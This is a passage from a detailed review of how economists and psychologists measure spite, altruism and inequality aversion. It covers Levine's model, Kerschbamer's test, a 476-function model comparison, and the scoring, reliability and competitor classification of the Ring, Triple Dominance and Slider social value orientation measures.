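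He then tested the model on the earlier moves without adjusting it further. It predicts that at player 1's second move altruists pass and everyone else grabs, and 25% of players passed, close to the 28% he counts as altruists. The model also predicts that even spiteful players pass at the first move, because the money will grow, and hardly anyone grabbed. It does less well at player 2's first move, where normal players were split even though passing should have been worth 9 cents more to them. On average, players fell short of the model's best choice by about 1.5 cents a game, compared with 14.5 cents for a model with only selfish players.

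This supports the model, but it is weak evidence about strong spite. At player 1's second move, a selfish player would earn $1.81 on average by passing and $1.60 by grabbing, so most players gave up money to grab. A fixed weight below about −0.08 is enough to explain this, so the game doesn't show whether a fifth of the population is near −0.9.

Levine also showed why spite can be common but go unnoticed in markets. In an auction that Roth and colleagues ran, nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller. The game is constant-sum as long as the seller sells, because a sale creates $10 whoever wins. A buyer who bids less only lets someone else have a share of that $10, so spiteful, selfish and altruistic buyers can all bid the same way.

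### Would most people pay to hurt a stranger?

Nearly three quarters of the people in this model have a negative coefficient. Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, objects that, by these values, 72% of the population would give up more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and 20% would give up more than 95 cents. He thinks such people would commit vandalism on a massive scale.

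Rotemberg's amounts are too high. The average coefficient in the model is −0.21, so a normal player puts a weight of about −0.22 on a stranger and would pay up to 22 cents to cost the stranger a dollar. For a spiteful player, the weight is about −0.69 and the most they would pay is 69 cents. One gets Rotemberg's figures only by leaving out the division by 1 + λ. His objection still holds after the correction, since it is hardly easier to believe that 72% of people would pay 20 cents to cost a stranger a dollar.

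The laboratory evidence that Rotemberg cites is also unaffected. In experiments by Charness and Rabin, 73% of subjects were willing to give up 100 units so that someone else gained 400, which requires a weight above 0.25 on the other person's payoff. Nobody in Levine's population would do this for a stranger, because even the altruists' weight on a stranger is about 0.13. The spiteful fifth of his population would also rather both people got nothing than accept 20 while the other person got 80, but almost all of Charness and Rabin's subjects accepted the 20.

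Levine's own paper contains similar evidence. He compared his types with a public goods game by Isaac and Walker, in which total contributions were what they would have been if between 0% and 29% of players, depending on the stakes, had given everything. That fits his estimate of 28% altruists well enough, although most contributors gave only part of what they had, which a linear utility function can't explain. He also tabulated an experiment by Palfrey and Prisbrey with groups of four. When giving cost a player 5, nobody gave if the other three gained 9 in total, but 60% gave if they gained 45. So people responded to how much the others gained, as a weight on y implies, but the 60% who gave is about twice his share of altruists.

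Van Huyck and colleagues ran a four-player game in which people could be spiteful as well as generous, and saw very little spite. Levine tried dividing his spite coefficients by the number of opponents, in case spiteful players mainly want to be ahead, but still predicted more spite than they saw. Players met only once and could not react to one another, and Levine took the result as a sign that retaliation involves more than learning an opponent's type.

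Rotemberg builds his model around retaliation. Most people in it are mildly altruistic and expect at least that much from others. When someone falls short, they become angry and enjoy harming that person. The weight they put on another person's payoff is slightly positive for strangers and turns sharply negative after an insult, whereas in Levine's formula it changes in proportion to the coefficient they believe the opponent has. Rotemberg's model seems to explain the ultimatum data better, since a rejection can simply be a response to a mean offer. However, in several experiments, proposers who make uneven offers earn less on average than those who split evenly. Without widespread spite, Rotemberg has to explain these offers by assuming that some proposers like taking risks.

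A dislike of having less than others does not explain the rejections equally well. Kagel and Wolfe changed the ultimatum game so that a rejection sent money to a third person. Responders with this dislike should then be more reluctant to reject, but the size of the payment made no significant difference. Blount found that responders' behaviour depends on whether the proposer or a computer made the offer. According to Rotemberg, Fehr and Schmidt's weights for being ahead and behind also imply that even splits should be as common in the dictator game as in the ultimatum game, but Forsythe and colleagues observed them in about 20% of dictator games and about half of ultimatum games.

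### Measuring each position separately

Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test shows more cleanly whether people's weights depend on their position, because the other person does nothing and so can't provoke them. Kerschbamer and Müller (2020), in *Social preferences and political attitudes*, gave the test to 2,794 members of the German Internet Panel, a probability sample of people aged 16 to 75.

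Each participant compares the same equal division, 10 euros each, with a list of unequal ones. In one list the other person gets 15 euros in every unequal division, and the participant's own amount starts low and rises from row to row. The participant marks the first row they prefer to 10 each. A selfish person switches once their own amount passes 10. Someone who has switched by 9 will give up 1 euro to raise the other's payoff by 5, so the weight they put on the other's payoff when behind is at least 0.2. Someone who holds out until 11 turns down smaller gains because the other would get 5 more, and has a weight of around −0.2.

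In another list the other person gets 5, and an early switch has the opposite meaning. Someone who chooses 9 for themselves and 5 for the other over 10 each gives up 1 to take 5 from a person who ends up with less than they do, which implies a weight of −0.2 or lower. Someone who switches only at 12 turns down smaller gains to spare the other a loss of 5, so their weight when ahead is around 0.4.

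Kerschbamer and Müller used three lists for each position, with 13, 15 or 17 euros for the other when the participant was behind and 3, 5 or 7 when ahead. They averaged each participant's answers into one score per position and paid out the choices of 250 people, chosen at random. The signs of the two scores place a person in one of the nine types:

| | Malevolent when ahead | Neutral when ahead | Benevolent when ahead |
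|---|---|---|---|
| **Benevolent when behind** | equality averse 2.9% | kiss-up 1.7% | altruistic 3.8% |
| **Neutral when behind** | kick-down 1.4% | selfish 5.0% | maximin 7.9% |
| **Malevolent when behind** | spiteful 9.0% | envious 3.5% | inequality averse 64.8% |

If people gave one fixed weight to another person's payoff, its sign would be the same whether they were ahead or behind. Only the altruistic, selfish and spiteful types fit this pattern, and together they make up 17.8% of the panel. Over 77% of participants were malevolent when behind, but only 13% when ahead. This is strong evidence that concern for others also depends on relative position. It suggests that classifying people as spiteful by how they treat someone richer would include many who are generous to someone poorer.

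The exact shares are less certain. In Kerschbamer's first trial of the test, fewer than a quarter of subjects made choices that fitted any form of inequality aversion, and fewer than 7% made choices that fitted spite. The shares also depend on the cutoff for selfishness. Kerschbamer and Müller count people as selfish only if they would not pay even 20 cents to change the other's payoff by a euro. If everyone who would pay no more than 80 cents to raise it by a euro also counted as selfish, the selfish share would rise from 5% to at least 52%.

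Many people in the largest group may also have been following a simple rule of choosing equal divisions. A participant who chooses 10 each in every row of every list gets the most malevolent possible score when behind and the most benevolent possible score when ahead, but may bear no ill will towards anyone better off. The German answers cluster at this combination of scores.

The direction of the difference is the same in both studies. About 95% of Kerschbamer's subjects and, judging by the signs alone, 94% of the German panel were at least as benevolent when ahead as when behind.

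The two-dimensional view depends on whether the two scores vary separately. Within persons they correlate at about −0.39, so people who give more when ahead tend to take more when behind, as they would if they disliked inequality, but one score predicts the other poorly. Older participants were more benevolent when ahead and more malevolent when behind. This pattern is impossible on a single scale from spite to altruism, but a stronger dislike of inequality among older people would explain it. More educated participants were more benevolent in both positions, which fits a single scale. Age and education, together with sex, income and several other traits, explain only about 2% of the variation in the score when ahead and 5% when behind.

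The participants' politics are harder to fit on a single scale. If political attitudes followed concern for others in a straight line, spiteful people would be further from altruists politically than selfish people are. Kerschbamer and Müller found that selfish participants were the most likely to vote for right-wing parties and the least keen on redistribution. Inequality-averse, altruistic and maximin participants were at the other end, and spiteful participants were in between. Spite may involve something that indifference lacks, but careless answers could also explain the result. People who mark rows at random will sometimes be classified as spiteful, and they would pull that group's politics towards the average.

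### A contest between 476 functions

Most studies compare a few utility functions chosen in advance. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) compares 476, built by switching 14 features on and off, such as a dislike of gaps or a separate exponent for each term. The 73 students in the study met in groups of four to eight and repeatedly chose between two divisions of points, with every payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5. In other rounds they predicted someone else's choice. The paper ranks the functions by the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which combines a function's errors with a penalty for each parameter. A lower score is better, and researchers usually treat a difference of more than 10 points as decisive.

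The winning function has seven parameters. With x′ and y′ for the payoffs in the option not taken, it is

U = p·(x − x′)^γ₁ + w·(y − y′)^γ₂ − α·(y − x)^γ₃ when behind

U = p·(x − x′)^γ₁ + w·(y − y′)^γ₂ − β·(x − y)^γ₃ when ahead

The parameter p is the weight on one's own payoff, w is a general weight on the other person's payoff, α is the dislike of being behind, and β is the dislike of being ahead. The exponents let large differences count more or less than proportionally.

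| Function | Parameters | BIC points behind the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 7 | 0 |
| Winner with extra weights for losses | 9 | 17 |
| General weight on y and a single dislike of gaps | 4 | 237 |
| Dislikes of being behind and ahead, no general weight on y | 3 | 442 |
| General weight on y only | 2 | 769 |
| Own payoff only | 1 | 1,444 |

By this criterion the one-weight function does much worse than the winning function, but the difference in how well they predict choices is smaller. The winning function typically assigned a probability of 69% to the choice a student made, compared with 65% for the one-weight function and 62% for pure self-interest. Guessing would give 50%.

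Much of the improvement comes from including a dislike of gaps between payoffs. The four-parameter function, which adds this dislike to the general weight and lets the weight on one's own payoff vary, is already 532 points better than the general weight alone. A dislike of gaps makes the weight on the other person depend on who is ahead, so a second circumstance is again needed to explain this part of the result.

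Stanley and colleagues go further and argue that altruism and social comparison are separate dimensions. Removing the general weight w from the winning function worsens the fit by about 442 points. Without w, they say, someone who enjoys hurting others would look merely very competitive. But when all the exponents are 1, one can raise p and β and lower w and α in step without changing any of the predicted choices. Only the function's curvature can distinguish a general wish for others to do badly from a wish to be ahead of them. The better fit may therefore mean that people respond to large payoffs out of proportion to their size, which is not evidence of how many motives they have.

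The ranking also doesn't settle whether a single scale could explain the data if students varied more widely along it. Each function used one set of parameters for the whole group, although some students were surely kinder than others, and extra parameters can absorb part of that variation. Ruling this out would require showing that the one-weight function still fits worse when each student has their own w. The data also mix students' own choices with their predictions, so the best-fitting function partly describes how people expect others to behave.

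Stanley and colleagues then fitted the winning function to each student separately. The average weight on one's own payoff was 0.68, and the average general weight on the other's was 0.05. That general weight was negative for 50.68% of the students according to the results section, but for about 27% according to the introduction. Even the higher figure does not mean that half the students were seriously spiteful, because with an average so close to zero, small errors are enough to give many students a weight with the wrong sign. The students also met the same partners repeatedly, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the hostility may have been punishment for earlier choices.

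Across students, w correlated with α at 0.46, so those with more general goodwill also seemed to mind being behind more. Some people may really be warm towards others but sore about losing. We would also expect this correlation if the estimates were unreliable, because when the exponents are close to 1, lowering w and α together and raising p and β to match barely changes the predicted choices.

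## How the ring, triple dominance and slider tests score people

Fitting a utility function requires many choices per person, and the result depends on which functions the researcher tries. Psychologists usually give everyone the same small set of choices instead and apply a fixed scoring rule. Most research on social value orientation uses one of three such tests: the Ring Measure, the Triple Dominance Measure or the Slider Measure. In each, a person chooses between ways of allocating points or money to themselves and a stranger. The stranger does nothing, so anger at a mean offer can't affect the choices.

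The scoring rules limit how much spite a test can measure, so a person's score may not show that they put a clearly negative weight on the other person's payoff.

### The ring

The psychologist Wim Liebrand published the Ring Measure in 1984. Its payoffs are 24 evenly spaced points on a circle, with the chooser's payoff on the horizontal axis and a stranger's on the vertical. The circle is centred on zero, so some points involve losses. The chooser makes 24 choices, each between two neighbouring points. The reference page *Ring Measure of Social Values* gives the example of choosing between $14.50 for oneself with −$3.90 for the stranger, and $13.00 with −$7.00. (The last figure is probably a misprint, since the point on the circle would be about −$7.50.) The second option costs the chooser $1.50 and makes the stranger lose more.

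To score the test, the researcher separately adds up what the person took for themselves and what they gave the other. These two totals define an arrow from the centre of the circle. Its direction is the person's SVO angle, and its length shows how consistent their choices were.

The length works as a check because each point appears in two of the 24 choices. Someone with a fixed weight picks their favourite point both times, never picks the point opposite it, and picks every other point once. Since all 24 points add up to zero, the total is the favourite point minus its opposite, an arrow twice as long as the circle's radius. With a radius of $15, the arrow is $30 long. Someone who chooses at random picks points from all sides of the circle, so the amounts mostly cancel and the arrow is short.

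By the same reasoning, a perfectly consistent person with a fixed weight always gets one of 24 angles, 15 degrees apart, so the angle is a coarser measure than it looks. By convention, people between −22.5 and 22.5 degrees are classed as individualists, and those between −67.5 and −22.5 degrees as competitors.

The ring's advantage is the range of motives it covers. A pure competitor scores −45 degrees and a pure aggressor −90, because they choose differently on six of the 24 items. But when Murphy and colleagues gave people both the ring and their own slider test, only 55% answered the ring consistently, compared with 98% for the slider.

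### The Triple Dominance Measure

The Triple Dominance Measure has nine items, each with three options. In one of them, the choice is between

- 480 for oneself and 480 for the other (prosocial)
- 540 for oneself and 280 for the other (individualist)
- 480 for oneself and 80 for the other (competitive)

The prosocial option has the highest total and pays both people equally, the individualist option pays the chooser most, and the competitive option gives the chooser the largest lead over the other person. A person who picks the same kind of option at least six times out of nine gets that label. Everyone else is unclassified, including someone whose five prosocial and four individualist choices accurately reflect mixed feelings.

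For someone with a fixed weight w, the prosocial option is worth 480 + 480w, the individualist option 540 + 280w and the competitive option 480 + 80w. Choosing the competitive option over the individualist one means giving up 60 to take 200 from the other person, which is worthwhile only when w is below −0.3. The amounts vary slightly between items, and the nine items listed by Liu and colleagues give switching points from −0.25 to −0.35. Five of them are exactly −0.3, so a person also crosses from individualist to competitor at −0.3 under the six-of-nine rule. The line between individualists and prosocials is at 0.3.

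A person with one fixed weight always makes at least six matching choices, except in an exact tie. So no single weight explains the choices of unclassified people, whether they have more complicated preferences or weren't paying attention.

### The Slider Measure

Murphy and colleagues designed the Slider Measure to give a finer score. They placed the ideal altruist, prosocial, individualist and competitor on a circle of radius 50, centred on the point where both people get 50, and joined every pair with a straight line. Each of the six lines is one main item. A person picks one of nine points along the line on paper, or any point on it online.

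| Item | From (self / other) | To (self / other) | What the move does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 15 | takes 70 from the other at no cost |
| 2 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 15 | takes 35 from the other at a cost of 15 |
| 3 | 85 / 85 | 50 / 100 | gives the other 15 at a cost of 35 |
| 4 | 85 / 15 | 50 / 100 | gives the other 85 at a cost of 35 |
| 5 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 | gives the other 50 at a cost of 50 |
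| 6 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 | gives the other 35 at a cost of 15 |

The score uses only the two averages over these items:

SVO angle = arctan[(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

A pure competitor, who wants the largest lead, chooses 85/15, 85/15, 85/85, 85/15, 100/50 and 100/50. The averages are 90 for self and 38.3 for the other, so the angle is arctan(−11.7/40), or −16.26 degrees. This is the lowest score anyone can get. It is well above −45 because half the items do not include the competitor's ideal point of 85/15, so the competitor has to accept a smaller lead on those items.

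A pure aggressor, who wants the other person to have as little as possible, makes the same six slider choices as a pure competitor. Both pick 85/15 whenever it is available, and on the remaining items the lowest payoff for the other person comes with the highest payoff for oneself. The slider therefore cannot distinguish a wish to win from a wish to harm regardless of one's own payoff, although the ring can.

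There are also nine optional items, which Murphy and colleagues added because people can score as prosocial for two reasons. Some want the highest total and others want equal payoffs. Each optional item crosses the line of equality. One runs from 100/70 to 90/100, where a person who wants equality stops at about 92.5 each and a person who wants the highest total goes to 90/100. For each person, the researcher measures the average distance from the equal choices and from the highest-total choices, and computes

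distance to equality / (distance to equality + distance to highest total)

A score of 0 means perfect inequality aversion and 1 means pure pursuit of the total. The test software presented in *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation SliderMeasure* (Crosetto, Weisel and Winter, 2019) stores this number as the "inequality aversion score", which is easy to misread because more inequality-averse people score lower. Among 79 consistently prosocial people, Murphy and colleagues counted 54% as closer to inequality aversion and 45% as closer to maximising the total. They also report a median of 0.571, which is impossible if more than half scored below 0.5, so it is safer to say that the two groups were similar in size.

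### A region of a scale, with a name

Papers often report that the slider "found" so many competitors, as if the test had sorted people into kinds. It returns a single number between −16.26 and 61.39, and the labels come afterwards. Murphy and colleagues worked out what perfectly consistent people of each kind would score and put the boundaries halfway between them:

| Label | Scores of ideal cases | Range that gets the label |
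|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 61.39 | above 57.15 |
| Prosocial | 37.09 to 52.91 | 22.45 to 57.15 |
| Individualist | −7.82 to 7.82 | −12.04 to 22.45 |
| Competitor | −16.26 | below −12.04 |

On this test, a competitor is someone who scores in the bottom four degrees of the scale. The boundary, −12.04, is the midpoint between −7.82 and −16.26 and was not chosen by looking for a gap in people's scores. Murphy and colleagues advise against using the categories at all.

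A competitor can easily score outside that region. Since −16.26 is the minimum, every lapse raises their score towards the individualist range. A person who makes the competitive choice five times but splits the points evenly on item 5, 75 each, scores −11.8 and counts as an individualist.

### What each weight scores

A person with a fixed weight goes to one end of every line, depending on whether their weight is above or below the rate at which that item trades one payoff for the other. As the weight rises, their choices change one item at a time, which gives seven possible scores:

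| Weight w | Item on which the choice has just changed | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.43 | | −16.26 | competitor |
| −0.43 to 0 | 2 | −7.82 | individualist |
| 0 to 0.41 | 1 | 7.82 | individualist |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 4 | 28.61 | prosocial |
| 0.43 to 1 | 6 | 37.09 | prosocial |
| 1 to 2.33 | 5 | 52.91 | prosocial |
| above 2.33 | 3 | 61.39 | altruist |

The value of −0.43 is −3/7, because item 2 lets people give up 15 to make the other person lose 35. Someone with a weight of −0.4 would pay up to 40 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, but still scores −7.82 and counts as an individualist, as does someone who would pay no more than 1 cent. Everyone with a weight below −3/7 scores −16.26, whether their weight is −0.5 or −5.

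The three tests therefore draw their lines in different places:

| Test | Competitor if w is below | Prosocial if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| Triple Dominance | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Slider | −0.43 | 0.41 |

The Triple Dominance Measure classifies people with weights between −0.43 and −0.30 as competitors, while the slider classifies them as individualists. This is one reason to expect fewer competitors on the slider, and a comparison of the two tests in 31 countries and regions did find fewer.

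The software by Crosetto and colleagues also converts each person's score into a weight by taking its tangent, which gives the wrong weight for altruists as well as for competitors. For example, it converts a score of 61.39 into a weight of 1.83, but someone with that weight should score 52.91. We can infer only the range of weights shown in the table from a score, and only for people who have a fixed weight.

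Most scores do not fall exactly on one of the seven values, because people stop partway along the lines. Some aim for equality, which gives 37.48 on the printed version. Others may value each extra point a little less than the last, or may hesitate. Scores still cluster near two of the seven values. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, found one spike at about 8 and another near 35 in a sample from a representative panel of Dutch households.

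The two spikes don't show that individualists and prosocials are distinct types, because the items would produce them even if weights varied smoothly across the population. Everyone with a weight between 0 and 0.41 scores 7.82, everyone with a weight between 0.43 and 1 scores 37.09, and hardly anyone falls in the gap between. The slider is finer than a test with three answers, but its peaks are partly a result of how its items are designed.

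People's rankings of the four ideals are a slightly better test of the one-scale view. Since each line joins two ideals, a person's six choices show which ideal they prefer in each pair. If the ideals lie on a scale from altruist through prosocial and individualist to competitor, a person should like them less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. Only eight of the 24 possible rankings fit this rule, and all the rankings that Murphy and colleagues list are among them. None of their subjects liked both extremes better than the middle. However, the test is easy to pass, because failing it would require someone to pay to help a stranger and also want the same stranger to have less, in the same situation and within a few minutes. The case for two motives doesn't depend on such people.

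### Spite towards someone who has less

The slider table shows a narrower problem. Harming the other person costs the chooser money only on item 2, where the price of harm is 3/7. On item 1 harm is free, and on the other four items the chooser earns more by harming the other. The nine optional items add no cases of costly harm, because on each of them one person's payoff rises as the other's falls. No item has a price of harm of 1 or more, so the slider test also can't detect the people that Levine's and Kerschbamer's assumptions exclude.

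The chooser always gets at least as much as the other person on the two slider items that can reveal hostility, and in every option of the Triple Dominance Measure. Yet members of Kerschbamer and Müller's German panel were far more often malevolent when behind than when ahead. The two most popular tests of social value orientation therefore measure spite only in the situation where it is less common. Someone who resents a richer stranger but is kind to a poorer one will score as prosocial or individualist, and the result will not show the resentment.

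The average values in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis imply a weight of about −0.30 when behind and 0.41 when ahead. A person with both weights gives on item 1, where giving is free, just fails to give on items 4 and 6, and scores 7.82. The negative weight doesn't affect the score, because the slider never lets this person give up money to reduce the other's payoff when behind.

### Levine's population takes the test

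Levine's three types have specific weights, so we can calculate how they would score when the other person has average character.

| Levine's type | Share | Weight | Slider score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28% | 0.13 | 7.82 | individualist |
| Normal | 52% | −0.22 | −7.82 | individualist |
| Spiteful | 20% | −0.69 | −16.26 | competitor |

The slider would give 20% competitors, 80% individualists and no prosocials. The Triple Dominance Measure would give the same result.

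Murphy and colleagues gave all three tests to 56 people at a European university, in three sessions a week apart. Averaged over the tests, about 59% were prosocial, 35% individualist and 3% competitive, and the rest could not be classified. On the slider alone, 58% were prosocial in one session and 64% in the other. Competitors made up 2% or 3%, which is one or two people, whereas Levine's figures would predict 11.

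Choosing a different coefficient for the altruists does not solve this problem. His ultimatum data allow a value as high as 0.90, which would raise the altruists' weight to about 0.6 and make them prosocial on the slider, but they would still be only 28% of the population. The other 72% can't become prosocial, because the normal type's coefficient has to be negative to fit the rejections.

Most slider individualists do not fit Levine's description of normal players either. Normal players put a negative weight on the other's payoff, so on item 1, where they can lower that payoff without lowering their own, they should leave the other with the minimum of 15 points. Levine's spiteful type should do the same, and the two types together make up 72% of the population. But in the Dutch sample of de Matos Fernandes and colleagues, the other received an average of 79.1 points out of a possible 85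 on this item in the first month, and more in later months. At most about 8% of the sample could have left the other with 15 in the first month. The Dutch choices were hypothetical, and people may be nicer when no money is at stake. But Murphy and colleagues paid for a random selection of choices, and the most common score among their individualists was 7.82, which requires giving the other the full 85.

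Part of the disagreement comes from treating every rejection as a sign of a negative weight. A person who dislikes inequality, with α = 1 and β = 0.6 in Fehr and Schmidt's model, would value an offer of 3 out of 10 in the ultimatum game at 3 − 1 × 4 = −1 and reject it. On the slider, they would choose the most equal division every time and score 37.48. The same preferences would therefore count as evidence for spite in the ultimatum game and put the person in the prosocial majority on the slider.

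Dislike of inequality can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for Blount's finding that responders treat a computer's offer differently from a person's. Provocation is more likely to explain the rest. In Levine's model, a mean offer only mildly lowers the weight a responder puts on the other player's payoff. To get enough rejections, he has to start most players with a negative weight, and the slider measures that starting weight. If people react more sharply, as Rotemberg assumes, they can begin with goodwill towards strangers and still reject mean offers.

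The way Murphy and colleagues paid people may also have raised their scores a little. Each person gave to one stranger and received from another, in a ring. Crosetto and colleagues note that a person in such a ring might give because they expect someone else to do the same for them. Their software offers an alternative in which both members of a pair choose, then one is picked at random and only that person's choices take effect. The payment method is unlikely to have raised scores much, since the Dutch respondents, who stood to gain nothing from one another, were prosocial at least as often.

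The slider therefore gives better evidence than Levine's estimates do about how people treat a stranger who has done nothing to them and has no more than they have. It does not show how they would treat someone who has insulted or outdone them.

### Do people score the same twice?

The slider was the most stable of the three tests in Murphy and colleagues' sample. Of the people who took it twice, a week apart, 89% got the same label both times, compared with 70% on the Triple Dominance Measure and 68% on the ring. The slider angles from the two sessions correlated at 0.915 and the ring angles at 0.599.

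The figure of 0.915 comes from 46 people, and later studies have found lower correlations. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues gave the slider to 495 people once a month for six months, and scores from any two months correlated at between 0.66 and 0.84. They also cite a study of Argentine students by Reyna and colleagues. In that study, scores correlated at 0.75 over a week when the choices were hypothetical, but at only 0.35 in a group of 62 when money was at stake.

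The longest study, *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025), followed online workers in the United States from 2015 to 2019. It began with 1,009 people, of whom 397 took part in the last round. The researchers paid for one randomly chosen decision, at 50 cents per 100 points. People's rank order on the slider correlated at 0.79 after a week, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. Over four years, the slider was a good deal more stable than a single dictator game (0.45) or prisoner's dilemma (0.29). It was less stable than personality questionnaires, most of which reached 0.7 or more over similar periods.

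So the score measures something lasting, but it is much less clear that competitors stay competitors. Frei and colleagues correlated people's answers to each item over two and four years. The correlations were 0.57 and 0.55 for item 4, which pits the altruist's ideal against the competitor's, but only 0.26 and 0.31 for item 2, which pits the individualist's ideal against the competitor's. They conclude that people are consistent in whether they consider others at all, but less consistent in how they do so.

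Item 2's low rank correlation could also have a more mundane explanation. A rank correlation can only be high if people differ, and on this item they hardly do. The Dutch respondents kept between 99.3 and 99.7 points on average out of a possible 100. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the ranking depends on a few odd responses, which may well be mistakes. Whichever explanation is right, the only item on which respondents must give up points to harm the other person is among the least reliable in the test.

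The samples also contain too few competitors to follow over time. Among the people Murphy and colleagues tested twice, the three tests produced four competitor classifications in the earlier session. One, on the slider, was repeated in the later session, and the other three changed to individualist. In the Dutch study, each month had 308 to 415 usable responses and at most one competitor. An overall figure such as 89% agreement therefore reflects almost entirely prosocials and individualists.

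### What happens to careless answers

Bakker and Dijkstra (2021), in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, confirmed in a sample of 88 students that the slider was the most stable of the three measures. They also tested how each measure scores random answers, and found that the slider puts the vast majority of them in the prosocial and individualist categories.

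The reason is that random choices lead to a result close to the boundary between individualists and prosocials. Their expected averages are 80 for self and 62.5 for the other, which corresponds to an angle of 22.6 degrees, and the boundary is at 22.45. Random answers scatter around it and give roughly equal numbers of both types, while fewer than one in a hundred should fall below −12.04, the cutoff for competitors. A sample full of people who weren't paying attention would therefore look like a normal population with hardly any competitors.

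On the Triple Dominance Measure, someone who answers at random has a 4.2% chance of picking six or more competitive options and being classified as a competitor. The chance is the same for each of the other two labels, so about 87% of random responders end up unclassified. This screens out most careless answers, but the few that get through can noticeably inflate the share of competitors, because true competitors are rare. If one person in ten answered at random, they would add 0.4 percentage points to that share, which was only 2% or 3% in Murphy and colleagues' sample.

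Researchers who use the slider can remove some of the noise by measuring the length of the arrow from the centre, as the ring does. The arrow's length is 41.7 for a pure competitor and nearly 43 for a pure individualist, but only 32.5 for the averages expected from random answers. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues dropped responses with a length below 35, along with those that ranked the four ideals in a circle, which removed 14% of responses. A cut-off of 40 would have raised their measure of agreement across the six months from 0.78 to 0.90, but it would have discarded more than a third of the responses. It would also start to remove people who answered carefully, because someone who stops halfway along several lines out of mixed feelings also produces a short arrow, and its length doesn't distinguish them from someone clicking at random.

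## Whether competitors differ in kind from individualists

A sample with one or two competitors can't show whether competitors are a separate kind of person, but Liu and colleagues had 913. They used data that Van Doesum and colleagues collected for a study published in 2021, and selected the 8,021 people, mostly students, who had taken both the Triple Dominance Measure and the Slider Measure.

The Triple Dominance Measure classified 11.4% of the whole sample as competitors, more than four times the slider's 2.7%. The Triple Dominance figure rises to 13.7% if the 1,349 people without a clear pattern are excluded.

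The labels from the two tests matched for 69.6% of the 6,672 people whom both could classify:

| | Prosocial on triple dominance | Individualist on triple dominance | Competitor on triple dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial on slider** | 2,934 | 606 | 215 |
| **Individualist on slider** | 647 | 1,546 | 532 |
| **Competitor on slider** | 13 | 13 | 166 |

Liu and colleagues expected at most about 80% agreement between the two tests, because people don't always get the same label twice even on the same test. This estimate is rough because it combines a percentage of repeated labels for one test with a correlation for the other, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the tests' unreliability.

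Almost everyone classified as a competitor on the slider is also a competitor on the Triple Dominance Measure, but only 18% of the Triple Dominance competitors are competitors on the slider. Most of the others are individualists on the slider, as expected for people with a weight between −0.43 and −0.30. The 215 who score as prosocial are harder to explain, because no fixed weight produces both labels. Careless answers could account for only a few of them. Even if all 1,349 unclassified people answered at random, such answering would have produced only about 66 of the 913 competitors.

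Liu and colleagues suggest that a competitive division may be more attractive as one of three separate options than as one end of a slider. They think it more likely that the slider misses real competitors than that the Triple Dominance Measure wrongly classifies others as competitors, because outside these tests, too, competitors seem to differ from other people.

### Where competitors separate from everyone else

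Liu and colleagues also calculated an angle for each slider item separately and compared the three Triple Dominance groups. The table lists the items by the weight at which a person with a fixed weight would switch from one end to the other:

| Slider item | Choice switches at w = | Prosocials | Individualists | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.43 | −1.9° | −2.2° | −13.0° |
| 1 | 0 | 41.7° | 29.8° | −0.9° |
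| 4 | 0.41 | 30.7° | −14.4° | −18.4° |
| 6 | 0.43 | 34.3° | 13.7° | 11.6° |
| 5 | 1 | 33.3° | 13.8° | 13.2° |
| 3 | 2.33 | 50.3° | 49.0° | 48.1° |

Competitors differ clearly from individualists only on items 1 and 2, where the most competitive division is not the one that pays the chooser most. The difference is small on item 4 and not statistically significant on items 3, 5 and 6. Liu and colleagues conclude that people can express a competitive orientation only when the options allow it. This is a good reason not to use items 3 to 6 to look for competitors.

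A single scale predicts the same pattern. On item 2, prosocials and individualists both have weights above −0.43, so only competitors choose differently. On items 5 and 6, individualists and competitors are both below the switching point, so only prosocials choose differently. Any yes-or-no decision divides a scale at one place, and everyone on the same side makes the same choice. So if competitors behave differently while prosocials and individualists behave alike, that is not enough to show that competitors are a different kind of person.

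The averages also suggest that many Triple Dominance competitors are not very hostile. On item 1, people can take from the other without giving anything up, so anyone who puts any negative weight on the other's payoff should score −45 degrees. The competitors' average is what they would score if about half of them took everything and the rest took nothing. On item 2, where taking 35 from the other means giving up 15, their average is much closer to 0, the score of someone who takes nothing, than to −45.

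Liu and colleagues also argue that competitive options make prosocials more prosocial. Their first reason is that prosocials scored higher on item 1 than on item 6. But giving is free on item 1 and costs something on item 6, so the same difference would appear if people gave more when it cost them less. Their second reason is that prosocials scored higher on item 4 than on item 5. But that comparison uses the slider's own labels to decide who is prosocial, and people in the table whom the Triple Dominance measure classed as prosocial showed the opposite pattern.

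The share of competitors on the Triple Dominance Measure varied widely between countries, from 3.3% in Sweden to 31.0% in South Africa. The two tests agreed more where competitors were rarer, which Liu and colleagues take as further evidence that the slider fails to detect competitors. Noisy answers could produce the same relationship. They lower agreement and push the three labels towards equal shares, which raises the share of the rarest label. Some national samples were also small.

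### Do competitors trust less than a single scale predicts?

Participants also took a test of social mindfulness, scored as the proportion of trials in which they left a unique object for the next person. A three-item scale measured general trust from 1 to 7. Participants estimated how many people in 100 would return a lost wallet containing 200 dollars, first among people in general and then in their own community.

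| Average, by Triple Dominance label | Prosocials | Individualists | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social mindfulness | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| General trust | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.31 |
| Wallets returned, people in general | 41.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| Wallets returned, own community | 61.3 | 58.1 | 51.0 |

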